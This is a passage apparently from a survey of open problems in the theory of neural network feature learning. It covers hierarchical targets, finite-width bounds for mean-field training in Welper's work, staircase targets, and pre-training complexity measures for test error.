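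The three-layer theorems of Nichani, Wang, Damian and Lee cover targets that are functions of one hidden nonlinear feature. For deeper hierarchies, Allen-Zhu and Li proved in 2020 that a form of stochastic gradient descent can learn features layer by layer while later layers correct errors in earlier ones. Their networks use quadratic neurons and special connections, and each level of the target must contribute much less than the one before. The remaining problem is to prove that standard L-layer networks learn targets with L nested levels from polynomially many examples, without requiring the levels' contributions to shrink so quickly.

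The theorems on feature learning require far wider networks than the experiments that test them use. *Barron Approximation and locally optimal weight densities for shallow neural networks* (Welper, 2026) describes sharp bounds for finite approximations to mean-field training as an open problem.

Knowing that an infinite-width network reaches zero loss does not determine how many neurons a finite network needs, because many distributions of neurons can represent the same function. Welper's example is |x − 1/2|^α on the interval from 0 to 1, with α between 1 and 1.5. Each ReLU neuron adds a kink at one point. If the kink locations are drawn from the best distribution, the error with m neurons shrinks like 1/√m, but if they are drawn uniformly, the standard bound is infinite. Welper therefore minimises the expected error of a finite sample of neurons instead of the error at infinite width. In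 an idealised version, this problem is convex, and all neurons contribute equally at a minimum. The result bounds the error at such a minimum but does not show how long training takes to reach one.

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues excludes staircase targets, in which the learner can find some directions only after it knows others. Spectral algorithms can handle these targets, but Zhang and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent on a neural network can provably learn them from nearly d examples.

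An open problem is to find a complexity measure that can be computed efficiently from the data and the random initialisation, before training, and that bounds the test error of a network whose features change. Arora and colleagues' quantity yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y depends only on the training data, but it bounds test error only in the kernel regime. Lei and Xie's path norm allows features to change but requires the trained weights. Reduced entropy requires no training run, but it involves the whole target and an exponentially small probability, and the theorem concerns sampling. The hardness results imply that no bound of the kind sought can be small for every target that a small network computes.
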